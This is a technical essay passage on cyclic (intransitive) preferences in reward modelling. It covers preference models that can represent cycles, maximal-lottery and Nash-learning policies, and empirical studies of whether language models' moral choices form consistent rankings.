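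When all 26 questions about the pain spectrum are equally frequent, the cyclic component is 27/26 in every pair, so the formula gives a loss of 0.135. The exact loss is 0.118, or 0.17 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Measured by squared log-odds, the cyclic component makes up 97% of the data, and the developer gets a complete ranking of 26 outcomes from the remaining 3%, the rankable part.

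Real data look very different. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two language models' answers. The full dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and keeping only connected pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds.

Some of this must be chance, because a limited number of votes will never match the underlying percentages exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was at least as high as the real one in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain all of the cyclic component, and the test rejects the hypothesis that any single set of scores produced the votes.

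The effect is small, however. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the formula predicts and about one fiftieth of the loss in the spectrum example. Allowing for chance reduces the loss to roughly 0.0013 bits. No single set of three models stands out as a cycle. The result also depends partly on how Xing treated ties, which were 31% of the votes. When he counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when he also included pairs with few votes.

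The cause is also uncertain. The votes combine many people and many kinds of question, so they could contain a cyclic component even if each voter had a consistent ranking for each question. Chatbot Arena chose which models people compared, and the options were language models, not moral outcomes. The result shows that the mismatch between scores and ordinary preference data can be slightly larger than chance would explain. It doesn't show how large the cyclic component would be in judgments about torture and hangnails.

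### Seeing more distinctions

The size of the cyclic component also depends on which options a model can tell apart. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Dong, Yu and Poupart study preference models that convert each answer into a list of features and calculate a score from them, so answers with identical features must get the same score. They prove that the model's excess loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the percentages, is the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as identical. The *agreement cost* arises when scores can't match the percentages that remain after the model merges those answers.

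In their example, three answers form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. A model whose only feature is the same for the first and third answers must give those two equal scores. On average, they beat the second answer exactly half the time, so the merged data contain no cycle, equal scores for all three answers fit perfectly, and all of the loss is embedding loss. A model that can distinguish all three answers has no embedding loss, but it must fit the whole cycle, so all of its loss is agreement cost.

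Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost in simulated data and in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone can't explain why adding more features then raised the total. If extra features only add distinctions, a perfectly fitted model does no worse with them than without them, because it can leave them unused. The agreement cost therefore can't rise by more than the embedding loss falls. Any increase in the total must come from imperfect fitting or from features that replace old distinctions with new ones.

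On the pain spectrum, a model may gain little from distinguishing all 26 pains. Suppose a model can tell only whether a pain belongs to the more intense half, A to M, or the milder half, N to Z, and the developer asks the 26 questions equally often. Only two of the questions, M against N and A against Z, compare pains from different halves. On average, 57.5% of judges choose the milder pain in these two pairs. The model therefore predicts 57.5% for any pain in the milder half over any in the more intense half, and 50% for any two pains in the same half. Its predictions match the end-to-end judgment and reverse only the step from M to N, whereas a model that can distinguish all 26 pains reverses every step. The coarser model's excess loss is still less than 1% larger than the other model's.

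## Preference models that can represent a cycle and how they choose

A developer who wants to keep the cyclic component of people's judgments needs a model that can predict it. One option is to show a language model a prompt and two answers together, and train it to predict which answer people will choose. Its predictions don't have to fit a ranking. But it has to compare every pair separately, which takes 4,950 predictions for 100 answers, and a prediction can change when the two answers swap places in the text. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that avoids both problems and can still represent a cycle.

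### A vector for each option

Their *General Preference Model* reads each answer once, as a scalar reward model does, but gives it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of one score. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, so we can draw each option as a point on a plane. If A is at $(a_1, a_2)$ and B is at $(b_1, b_2)$, the model predicts

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

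Swapping A and B changes only the sign, a property called *skew-symmetry*. A model that predicts 70% for A over B must therefore predict 30% for B over A. With longer vectors, the model applies the formula to each pair of coordinates and adds the results.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where every option's second number is 1. The formula then becomes $a_1 - b_1$, the difference between two scores. The options then lie on a straight line, and their order along the line is the ranking.

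The model can represent a cycle only if the options surround the point (0, 0). Suppose the three rescues from the first example are 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. A, which saves ten thousand arms, is at (1, 0). B, which saves one life, is at (−0.5, 0.87), and C, which saves ten million fingers, is at (−0.5, −0.87). The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.87 for B over C and 0.87 for C over A. The model therefore predicts that about 70% of people make each of the three judgments. Doubling the length of every vector raises the prediction to 97%.

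Two numbers per option are also enough for the pain spectrum. In the earlier example, 73% of judges preferred each outcome to the next and 88% preferred Z to A, and no set of scores could match those figures. The model reproduces all 26 percentages if the 26 outcomes are placed in order around a circle with a radius of about 2.08, with 13.3 degrees between neighbours and the remaining 27.4 degrees between Z and A. Because the fit is exact, it no longer depends on how often the developer asks each question.

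The predictions for the other 299 pairs are less reliable. The same circle predicts that about 99% of judges would prefer A to H and about 99% would prefer U to A, but nobody asked judges about either pair. Doubling the length of every second vector and halving the rest would leave the 26 fitted percentages unchanged but alter many of the other predictions. A developer who wants to know what people think about pains a moderate number of steps apart still has to ask them.

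Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among $k$ options if it represents each option with $2k$ numbers. In practice they use between two and eight numbers per option, which a small extra layer computes from the language model's internal representation of the answer. A second layer computes the weight of each pair of numbers from the prompt alone.

### Tests on constructed cycles

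To test whether the model could learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers that formed a cycle if the criterion changed between comparisons. For example, one answer might beat a second on honesty, while the second beat a third on helpfulness. This gave them four datasets, each with a few hundred examples.

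The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets. A Bradley–Terry model scored 50% on one dataset, no better than guessing, and about 62% on the others. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so it could hardly have done much better. The test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs, and the models went through the training data 50 times. The result is therefore good evidence that the General Preference Model can store cycles, but weaker evidence that it would predict new ones.

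It also provides little evidence about moral judgment, because no one's judgments of these answers formed a cycle. The researchers created the cycle by changing the criterion between comparisons. On Temkin's account of the pain spectrum, different considerations also decide different comparisons, but each comparison is a judgment about which outcome is better all things considered.

The General Preference Model averaged 82.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry, when both were built on the small language model Gemma-2B. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%.

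### Adding a score back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model has trouble with an option that beats every option in a cycle. Suppose a fourth rescue, D, saves everyone whom A, B and C would save. Almost everyone would judge D better than each of the others, whether or not their judgments of A, B and C form a cycle.

A model with two numbers per option can't represent an option D that beats every option in a cycle. The two numbers place each option on a plane, where D beats exactly the options that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Options that all lie within one half-turn can't form a cycle, because their order around the arc is a ranking. Every cycle therefore includes at least one option that D doesn't beat. For example, if A, B and C are evenly spaced, D's log-odds against them add up to zero wherever D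 is, so D can't beat all three.

Four numbers per option are enough to represent both the cycle and D. A, B and C keep their positions on the circle in the first two coordinates, and all three have (1, 0) as their last two. If D is at (0, 0, 0, −3), its log-odds against each of the others are 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, and the cycle is unaffected.

Huang and colleagues also prove that, however many coordinates a model has, the vectors in a cycle can be arranged so that no option D can beat the whole cycle. The proof holds those vectors fixed, and its example places them on the same circle in every pair of coordinates. A model in training could instead move them onto one larger circle in a single pair, which would keep the predictions for the cycle the same and free the other coordinates for D. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model with four or more coordinates would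 fail to learn such data.

Their own solution is the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model*, which gives each option a score as well as a vector and adds the two predictions:

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = (s_A - s_B) + (a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1).$$

This builds the split between a rankable part and a cyclic part into the model. D can beat A, B and C by having a higher score, while the vectors represent the cycle.

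In a test with data like that of Zhang and colleagues, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models learned in two stages. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as they identified the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle.

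The gains on ordinary data were small. RewardBench 2 is a harder benchmark in which a model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The table gives average accuracy for the best version of each model:

| Model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
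| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model's lead of 0.85 points on Llama is about as large as the effect of minor design choices. When Huang and colleagues removed the rule that every vector must have length 1, one version of the hybrid model lost 0.97 points and another gained 0.58. A question with one good answer and three bad ones contains no cycle, so a scalar reward model could in principle get every such question right. The hybrid model's lead therefore didn't come from representing cycles in the test questions. Neither version of RewardBench includes cyclic moral judgments.

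A developer also can't use the vector part of a trained hybrid model to measure how cyclic people's judgments are. That part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked one trained model and found that its vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so some of the ranking had probably ended up in them.

### A policy that no other policy beats

A preference model that predicts a cycle still needs a rule for choosing an answer. When a model gives each answer a score, training can push a language model towards the highest-scoring one, but every answer in a cycle loses to another. Averaging how often each answer is preferred to the others, as the Borda count does, would turn the cycle back into a ranking.

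The main alternative is to pick an answer at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. A *policy* is a rule, such as a language model, that gives the probability of each possible answer. To compare two policies, we draw an answer from each and ask how often people prefer the first policy's answer. A *maximal lottery* is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of such comparisons. It is also a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to beat the other. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in voting theory in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the idea in 1984.

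*Nash learning from human feedback* (Rémi Munos and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to play this game. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods approximate maximal lotteries.

Suppose that 70% of people judge A better than B, 60% judge B better than C, and 80% judge C better than A. A then beats B by 40 percentage points, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 60. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities in the lottery. If some option did better than break even against the lottery, always choosing that option would beat it. When all three options have a chance of being chosen, each must therefore exactly break even:

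$$40p_B = 60p_C, \qquad 20p_C = 40p_A, \qquad 60p_A = 20p_B.$$

The solution is a lottery that saves the arms with probability $p_A = 1/6$, the life with probability $p_B = 1/2$ and the fingers with probability $p_C = 1/3$. Every other policy is a mixture of the three options, so it can't beat the lottery either.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data, with every pair compared equally often, ranks C first because C wins 60% of its comparisons, while A and B each win 45%. A language model trained hard on these scores would nearly always recommend saving the fingers, although 60% of people think saving the life is better. The lottery chooses B most often because B beats C, and C's biggest win is over A, which the lottery seldom chooses.

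Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium policy gives a single answer if one option beats every other by a majority, and randomises otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses log-odds instead of percentages, which changes the probabilities in the example slightly, to 15%, 53% and 32%. Log-odds meet the conditions that *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives for a policy to choose a majority winner when one exists and randomise otherwise.

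Maximal lotteries also avoid some faults of a single score. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five people prefer blue to red. When a third option, green, is added, the three who prefer blue rank green last, and the other two rank it between red and blue. No one's preference between red and blue has changed, but red now wins seven individual comparisons and blue six, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks red first. The lottery still chooses blue every time because blue beats each of the others by three votes to two.

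Near-duplicates, which can change a Bradley–Terry ranking, also have less effect here. If we add a rescue that saves ten million and one fingers, the two finger rescues split C's probability of one third, and the chance of saving the life stays at one half.

### Learning the lottery by self-play

A prompt has too many possible answers to solve for the equilibrium exactly, so developers approximate it through *self-play*. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, the language model writes five answers to each prompt, and a preference model predicts how often each would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that do better than average, and the process repeats with the updated model.

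When preferences form a cycle, the policies this procedure produces can keep circling from round to round, but their average provably approaches the equilibrium. For example, if the three rescues start with equal probabilities, the first round favours C, which has the best average. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B.

The practical benefits so far are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by self-play, using preference models built on Gemma-2B. After three rounds, an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4-turbo's 45.6% of the time when it was trained with the General Preference Model and 42.1% with Bradley–Terry. But the General Preference Model version's answers were also about 17% longer, and judges tend to favour long answers. After an adjustment for length, the Bradley–Terry version was ahead by 40.0% to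 36.1%.

Huang and colleagues got better results by giving the scores extra weight in the early rounds and adding the cyclic part gradually. In one experiment, the length-adjusted win rate was 41.9% with this schedule, 40.6% with constant weights, and 38.7% when the cyclic part came first. These figures don't measure how such a model would handle a moral cycle.

### Two other ways to set the probabilities

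Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent even though there is no opponent. Their method starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it with another. If the starting model gives every answer the same probability, the chance of moving to a new answer can be proportional to the odds that people prefer it to the current one.

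Suppose the current answer is C. The odds of preferring A to C are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the odds of preferring B to C are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Staying at C has a weight of 1. Dividing each of these numbers by their sum gives a 9% chance that the next answer is A, a 55% chance that it is B and a 36% chance that it is C. After many moves, the process spends about 28% of its time at A, 32% at B and 40% at C, whichever answer it started from.

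These figures are quite far from the maximal lottery, but most of the difference comes from a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which most training includes in practice. Koriyama and Liang compare their method with a form of Nash learning that includes this penalty, which gives 25%, 33% and 42%. They prove that the two methods give almost the same results when the data are close to a ranking, and in this example the results remain close even though the data are strongly cyclic.

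Their method can also improve an answer during use. Suppose each of Condorcet's three voters wants their own favourite option, and the system moves from each answer to the one that most voters prefer to it. A voter then needs two answers on average to reach her favourite, instead of three with random draws from the equilibrium. This is convenient when the choice is between colours, but on a moral question it would help users keep asking until they heard the conclusion they wanted.

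Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both standard methods ignore minorities. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a fully trained scalar method and Nash learning both give the first answer every time, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. Kim and colleagues want the probability of giving each answer to reflect the share of people who would rank it first.

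Choices between pairs limit the share of people who can rank an option first, though they don't reveal the exact share. If only 20% of people prefer A to C, at most 20% can rank A first. An option's limit is its lowest share against any rival, which is 20% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to its limit, which gives 2/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/9 for C.

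| Method | Save the arms (A) | Save the life (B) | Save the fingers (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the highest Bradley–Terry score | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Nash learning with a penalty | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Markov chain | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Population-proportional | 22% | 33% | 44% |

The reasoning behind the last row fails in this example because it assumes that everyone has a consistent ranking. If everyone did, each person would put some option first, and the three limits would add up to at least 100%. They add up to only 90%, so no group of people with consistent rankings could have produced these figures. The method has no interpretation for people whose own judgments form a cycle. It works well for Condorcet's three voters, where each limit is one third and each option is one person's favourite.

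Proportionality can also lead to less popular choices. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its recommendations to a random film about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 78% for the scalar method. However, on average it gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while the other methods gave some people's favourites zero probability. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always choose a majority winner and also guarantee every group's favourite some share of the probability. They offer a setting that adjusts the balance between these two aims.

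### Random answers to moral questions

Drawing at random is harmless when the options are colours or films, but drawing between the three rescues means that people in identical situations get different moral advice. If two rescue services ask the same question and the language model follows the maximal lottery, there is a 61% chance that it gives them different recommendations. The developer could make one draw and give everybody the same answer, but between 60% and 80% of people would judge that answer worse than one of the alternatives.

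Lotteries are sometimes fair, and many people would toss a coin to decide which of two equally endangered people to save, since that gives both a chance. But the probabilities in a maximal lottery don't measure the strength of anyone's claim. Suppose the share of people who judge C better than A rises from 80% to 90%, and their other judgments stay the same. This lowers the probability of C, saving the fingers, from 33% to 29%, although more people favour it. It also raises the probability of B, saving the person in danger of death, from 50% to 57%, although people changed their minds only about arms and fingers. Kim and colleagues' own method doesn't have this fault, and would raise the probability of C from 44% to 50%.

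The lottery's probabilities also depend on which options are available. If only B and C are possible, B has a 60% majority, so the lottery always saves the life. If A is also possible, the chance of saving the life drops to one half, and the chance of saving the fingers rises from zero to one third. Removing an option that the lottery never chooses makes no difference, but removing one that it sometimes chooses can change the probabilities of the others. This shift comes from the arithmetic of majorities and would be the same whatever reasons people had for their judgments, even though some views in ethics hold that the other available outcomes can affect which of two is better.

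The lottery's guarantee covers only how well it performs on average, before the draw. After the draw, the rescue service has to act on one recommendation, and most people judge some other available rescue better. People who believe in cycles face the same difficulty when they choose from a whole cycle, and randomising doesn't remove it.

The best argument for randomising is that it avoids false certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that when a cycle is perfectly balanced, small accidents in training can give one option a slightly higher score, which further training then turns into a firm recommendation. A policy that chooses each of the three options with equal probability at least reflects that none of them beats both of the others.

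But a user who asks once sees one answer, not the probabilities, and that answer may sound as confident as any other. Like a single score, the lottery can't distinguish a unanimous cycle from the reverse cycle, because both give each option a probability of one third. Nash learning also hides disagreement whenever there is a majority winner, however narrow its lead.

The preference model's predictions about each pair contain the information that the lottery leaves out. A language model with access to them could report to the rescue service that most people judge saving the arms better than saving the life, saving the life better than saving the fingers, and saving the fingers better than saving the arms. This would describe the disagreement without a random draw, so everyone who asked would get the same answer. An AI system that had to carry out one of the rescues itself would still need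 a way to choose.

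## Whether language models' moral choices form a ranking

Training with a scalar reward model does not guarantee that a language model's choices are transitive. A reward model that scored the three rescues themselves would have to rank them, but in practice it scores answers to a prompt. Suppose users ask in three separate prompts whether to save the arms or the life, the life or the fingers, and the fingers or the arms. The reward model could score "the arms" above "the life" in the first, "the life" above "the fingers" in the second, and "the fingers" above "the arms" in the third. These six scores don't contradict one another because each belongs to a different combination of prompt and answer, and a language model trained on them would answer in a cycle. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also warn against confusing a reward model's scores with a language model's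 own values.

To find out whether a language model's moral choices form a ranking, researchers therefore have to test the choices directly.

### Seven kinds of wrongdoing

Wasson and colleagues tested five language models with one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. Each description violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. They gave the models two descriptions at a time and asked which was morally worse. In one pair, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, which violates physical care, and a man cancels on his blind date as soon as he sees her, which violates emotional care.

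Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of descriptions, ordered from most to least severe based on earlier human ratings, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each language model, or 60 sets in all.

The researchers needed to ask each question only once, because they could read the probability of each answer directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before writing each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. The prompt asked for only a number, 1 or 2, so the first token was the whole answer. With people, the researchers would have had to estimate the probabilities from many answers to the same question.

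They then checked each set against the three statistical models that researchers have applied to people: a single ranking followed at least half the time, a single ranking followed at least 90% of the time, and a mixture of rankings. The last column of the table shows the number of blocks in which swapping the two descriptions did not change the result.

| Language model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings | Same result in both orders |
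|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The choices were far from random. Only 0.24% of the about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 comparisons follow a ranking, so a language model that guessed would almost never pass even the most lenient test. Most of the failures were also small. In 15 of the 24 sets that fitted no single ranking, only one of the 35 possible groups of three principles formed a cycle, compared with an average of almost nine for random answers.

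Fewer sets fitted a mixture of rankings than fitted a single ranking, because the mixture test restricts the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions. The mixture test was also stricter here than it is for people, because the researchers knew the language models' probabilities almost exactly and so counted even a small departure as a failure. A study of people has to allow for departures that could be due to chance.

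The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. A language model might have good reason to rank the principles differently in different blocks, because the acts are different, but swapping the two descriptions doesn't change the acts. In 26 of the 30 blocks, the swap changed the ranking or the cycles. In one order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven acts in its block and cancelling the date as the second least bad. In the other order, it ranked them the other way round.

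### Averages and separate answers

Many studies of language models' values average the answers to different questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and only Llama 4 still had cycles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini now had the same ranking, from highest to lowest: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority and loyalty. DeepSeek's and Grok's rankings differed only slightly from it. In all four rankings, as in most people's, physical harm is the worst violation and disloyalty the least bad.

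For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the 12 separate sets. The researchers say the same about GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth block, in both orders. An exact match is also a strict test, since there are 5,040 possible rankings, and DeepSeek's averaged ranking differs from one of its separate rankings only in the order of two neighbouring principles. Gemini's results are stronger evidence that averaging can mislead. None of its 12 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but their average did, and the average put physical harm first although Gemini had put it last in two of the sets.

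If every set of choices fits some mixture, their average fits the combination of those mixtures. If some sets don't fit, the average may still fit, because averaging tends to bring the probabilities closer to 50%, where the test is easiest to pass.

With a single ranking, averaging can also do the reverse and create a cycle. In an example from the study, both sets of choices follow a ranking:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
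|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | B, C, A |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | none |

A study that reports a language model's "values" from pooled answers may therefore describe a ranking that the model seldom follows. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to cancel a bias towards whichever option comes first, but a user asks a question in only one order, and Grok's answer about the squirrel depends on that order. Researchers could also report how many of the separate sets fit the pooled ranking, to show how much it leaves out.

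The agreement between the four averaged rankings may also have little to do with moral principles. People rated the violations of physical care as more severe than the violations of loyalty in every block. In the most severe block, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. A language model could rank the first act as worse without giving physical care priority over loyalty in general.

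### Cycles and weaker inconsistencies

Some reports that language models have intransitive preferences describe something weaker than a cycle. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 3,302 dilemmas that become more serious over five steps. At each step, the model chose between two actions, given its earlier choices. The researchers had labelled each action with the moral value it served, so they could count how often the models chose one value over another.

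They report that DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% of the time, and care over fairness 52% of the time, and they call this pattern non-transitive. But all three majorities fit the ranking of care, sanctity, fairness, and the percentages also fit a mixture of rankings. The percentages don't fit a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, because the first two would predict 66% for care over fairness. The figures for GPT-4o and GLM-4-Air have the same pattern. These choices have a cyclic component, but they don't form a cycle. Each percentage also pools many different dilemmas, so it can't show whether the language model's choices were consistent within any one of them.

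Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found a cycle. They used characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, and asked seven language models which of two people to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across all seven models, the choices departed from a single set of scores by more than random error could explain, even when they kept the wording and presentation order the same.

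Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings, because it learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values. In most of their tests, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices between unfamiliar pairs better than one ranking did. This is compatible with the finding that few sets of choices fit a mixture exactly, because they tested only whether several rankings predict better than one. They also collected answers with four wordings and in both orders, and pooling such answers makes a mixture easier to fit.

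A language model's moral choices can take several rankings to describe even if the model doesn't have several moral outlooks. When OLMo 3 7B, a small language model, was asked which of two US cities has more people, the same method found about five rankings in its answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. These models were confused about particular cities, and similar confusion could cause some of the inconsistency in moral choices.

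Cycles can also arise when language models judge other models' answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that these judgments can be intransitive, so a ranking of the judged models may depend on which model is used as the baseline for comparison.

### Capability and reasoning

More capable language models may make fewer cyclic choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or a law that lets AI systems own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that guessing would produce. But the researchers combined the answers from both presentation orders. Three outcomes chosen at random are also often very different in value, which makes them easy to rank.

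In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose tasks and then carry them out. When choosing between questions to answer, the more capable models again had fewer cycles, partly because some weaker models strongly favoured options based on their position. After the researchers excluded those models, the trend was weaker for questions and no longer statistically significant for professional tasks.

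A more demanding test found less consistency and no clear link with capability. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a language model prefers a statement to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version to that alternative. When language models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But as the versions improved, the models often became less likely at some point to choose them over the same alternative. On average, only about 60% of the seven-version sequences had no such fall.

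This method resembles Pummer's comparison of every pain with the same two years of torture, except that only one feature of the statement changes, so there is no trade-off between intensity and duration. It is also strict, because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and reasoning before answering usually helped:

| Language model | Sequences with no fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
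|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Reasoning can also make a bias worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when four small language models (8 or 9 billion parameters) explained their reasoning first, an option's position had a larger effect, and in one case the effect reversed direction.

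These results limit how far the study of seven principles applies to current systems. All five language models in that study answered without reasoning, because the researchers could not read the probabilities after a model had deliberated. The first token can also differ from the answer a model would give in a full reply. The researchers queried the five models between January and April 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide the probabilities. Nobody has yet put the same 21 comparisons to reasoning models, so it is unknown whether deliberation would remove the cycles or the effect of order.

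None of these studies tested a spectrum argument either. A language model that ranks seven kinds of wrongdoing consistently could still give cyclic answers about the pain spectrum.

### Rankings without moral judgment

A language model can make perfectly transitive choices without considering anything moral. If it always judged the longer description to be morally worse, its choices would form a ranking by length. Even a language model that ignored the descriptions could pass all three tests. Suppose the seven acts are on a fixed list, the act that comes earlier on the list always appears first in the question, and the language model always answers "1". Its choices then form a ranking identical to the list. Swapping the order of every pair reverses the ranking, and the language model passes again. Only comparing its choices under the two orders reveals that the content made no difference.

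Wasson and colleagues therefore treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for moral competence. They define competence as producing suitable answers because of the morally relevant facts, and weighing values against each other is one part of it.

A language model that chooses consistently may still be unable to explain how it weighs the outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave GPT-5 and other language models medical cases and inferred from their decisions how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The decisions were fairly consistent, but the models described their own weightings poorly.

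Whether transitivity is necessary depends on the dispute about value. If Temkin is right that different considerations can matter in different comparisons, a competent judge could weigh every pair correctly and still produce a cycle. This might justify some of the cycles among the seven principles, but not a verdict that changes when the same two acts are presented in the opposite order.

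## When imposing a ranking corrects people and when it loses something

Moral judgments can form a cycle because of the order in which two options were described, or because the person had good reasons for each choice. These cycles look the same in a record of choices, and imposing a ranking removes both. That corrects the data in the first case but loses the person's reasons in the second. The table lists seven possible causes of a cycle in moral comparisons.

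| Cause of the cycle | What would reveal it | What a ranking does |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The cycle disappears when the same person answers many times | Repairs the data |
| Order or framing | Answers change when the options swap places or the wording changes | Repairs the data if the questions were balanced |
| A difference that people overlook | Answers change when someone points the difference out | Repairs the data only if it drops the right judgment |
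| Pooling of people who disagree | Each person's own answers form a ranking | Hides a disagreement |
| A consideration that matters only in some comparisons | People give different reasons for different pairs and stand by them | Deletes a distinction, which may be a good one |
| Vagueness or incommensurability | People answer "neither", even after a small improvement to one option | Adds an order that isn't there |
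| Betterness that really cycles | No survey could show it | Rejects a true judgment |

### Unstable answers

Studies of kidney allocation give the best idea of how often people contradict themselves on moral questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the patients' positions and shuffling the order of their features. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. These people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy questions and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

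A larger survey found much the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people six repeated questions over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and most often when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

A person with a consistent ranking who makes errors on 14% of comparisons would give circular answers to a set of three about 12% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, she would do so about 1% of the time. Surveys of moral preferences almost always ask each question once, so their data on hard choices probably contain many cycles caused only by error, and fitting a ranking is a reasonable way to remove them.

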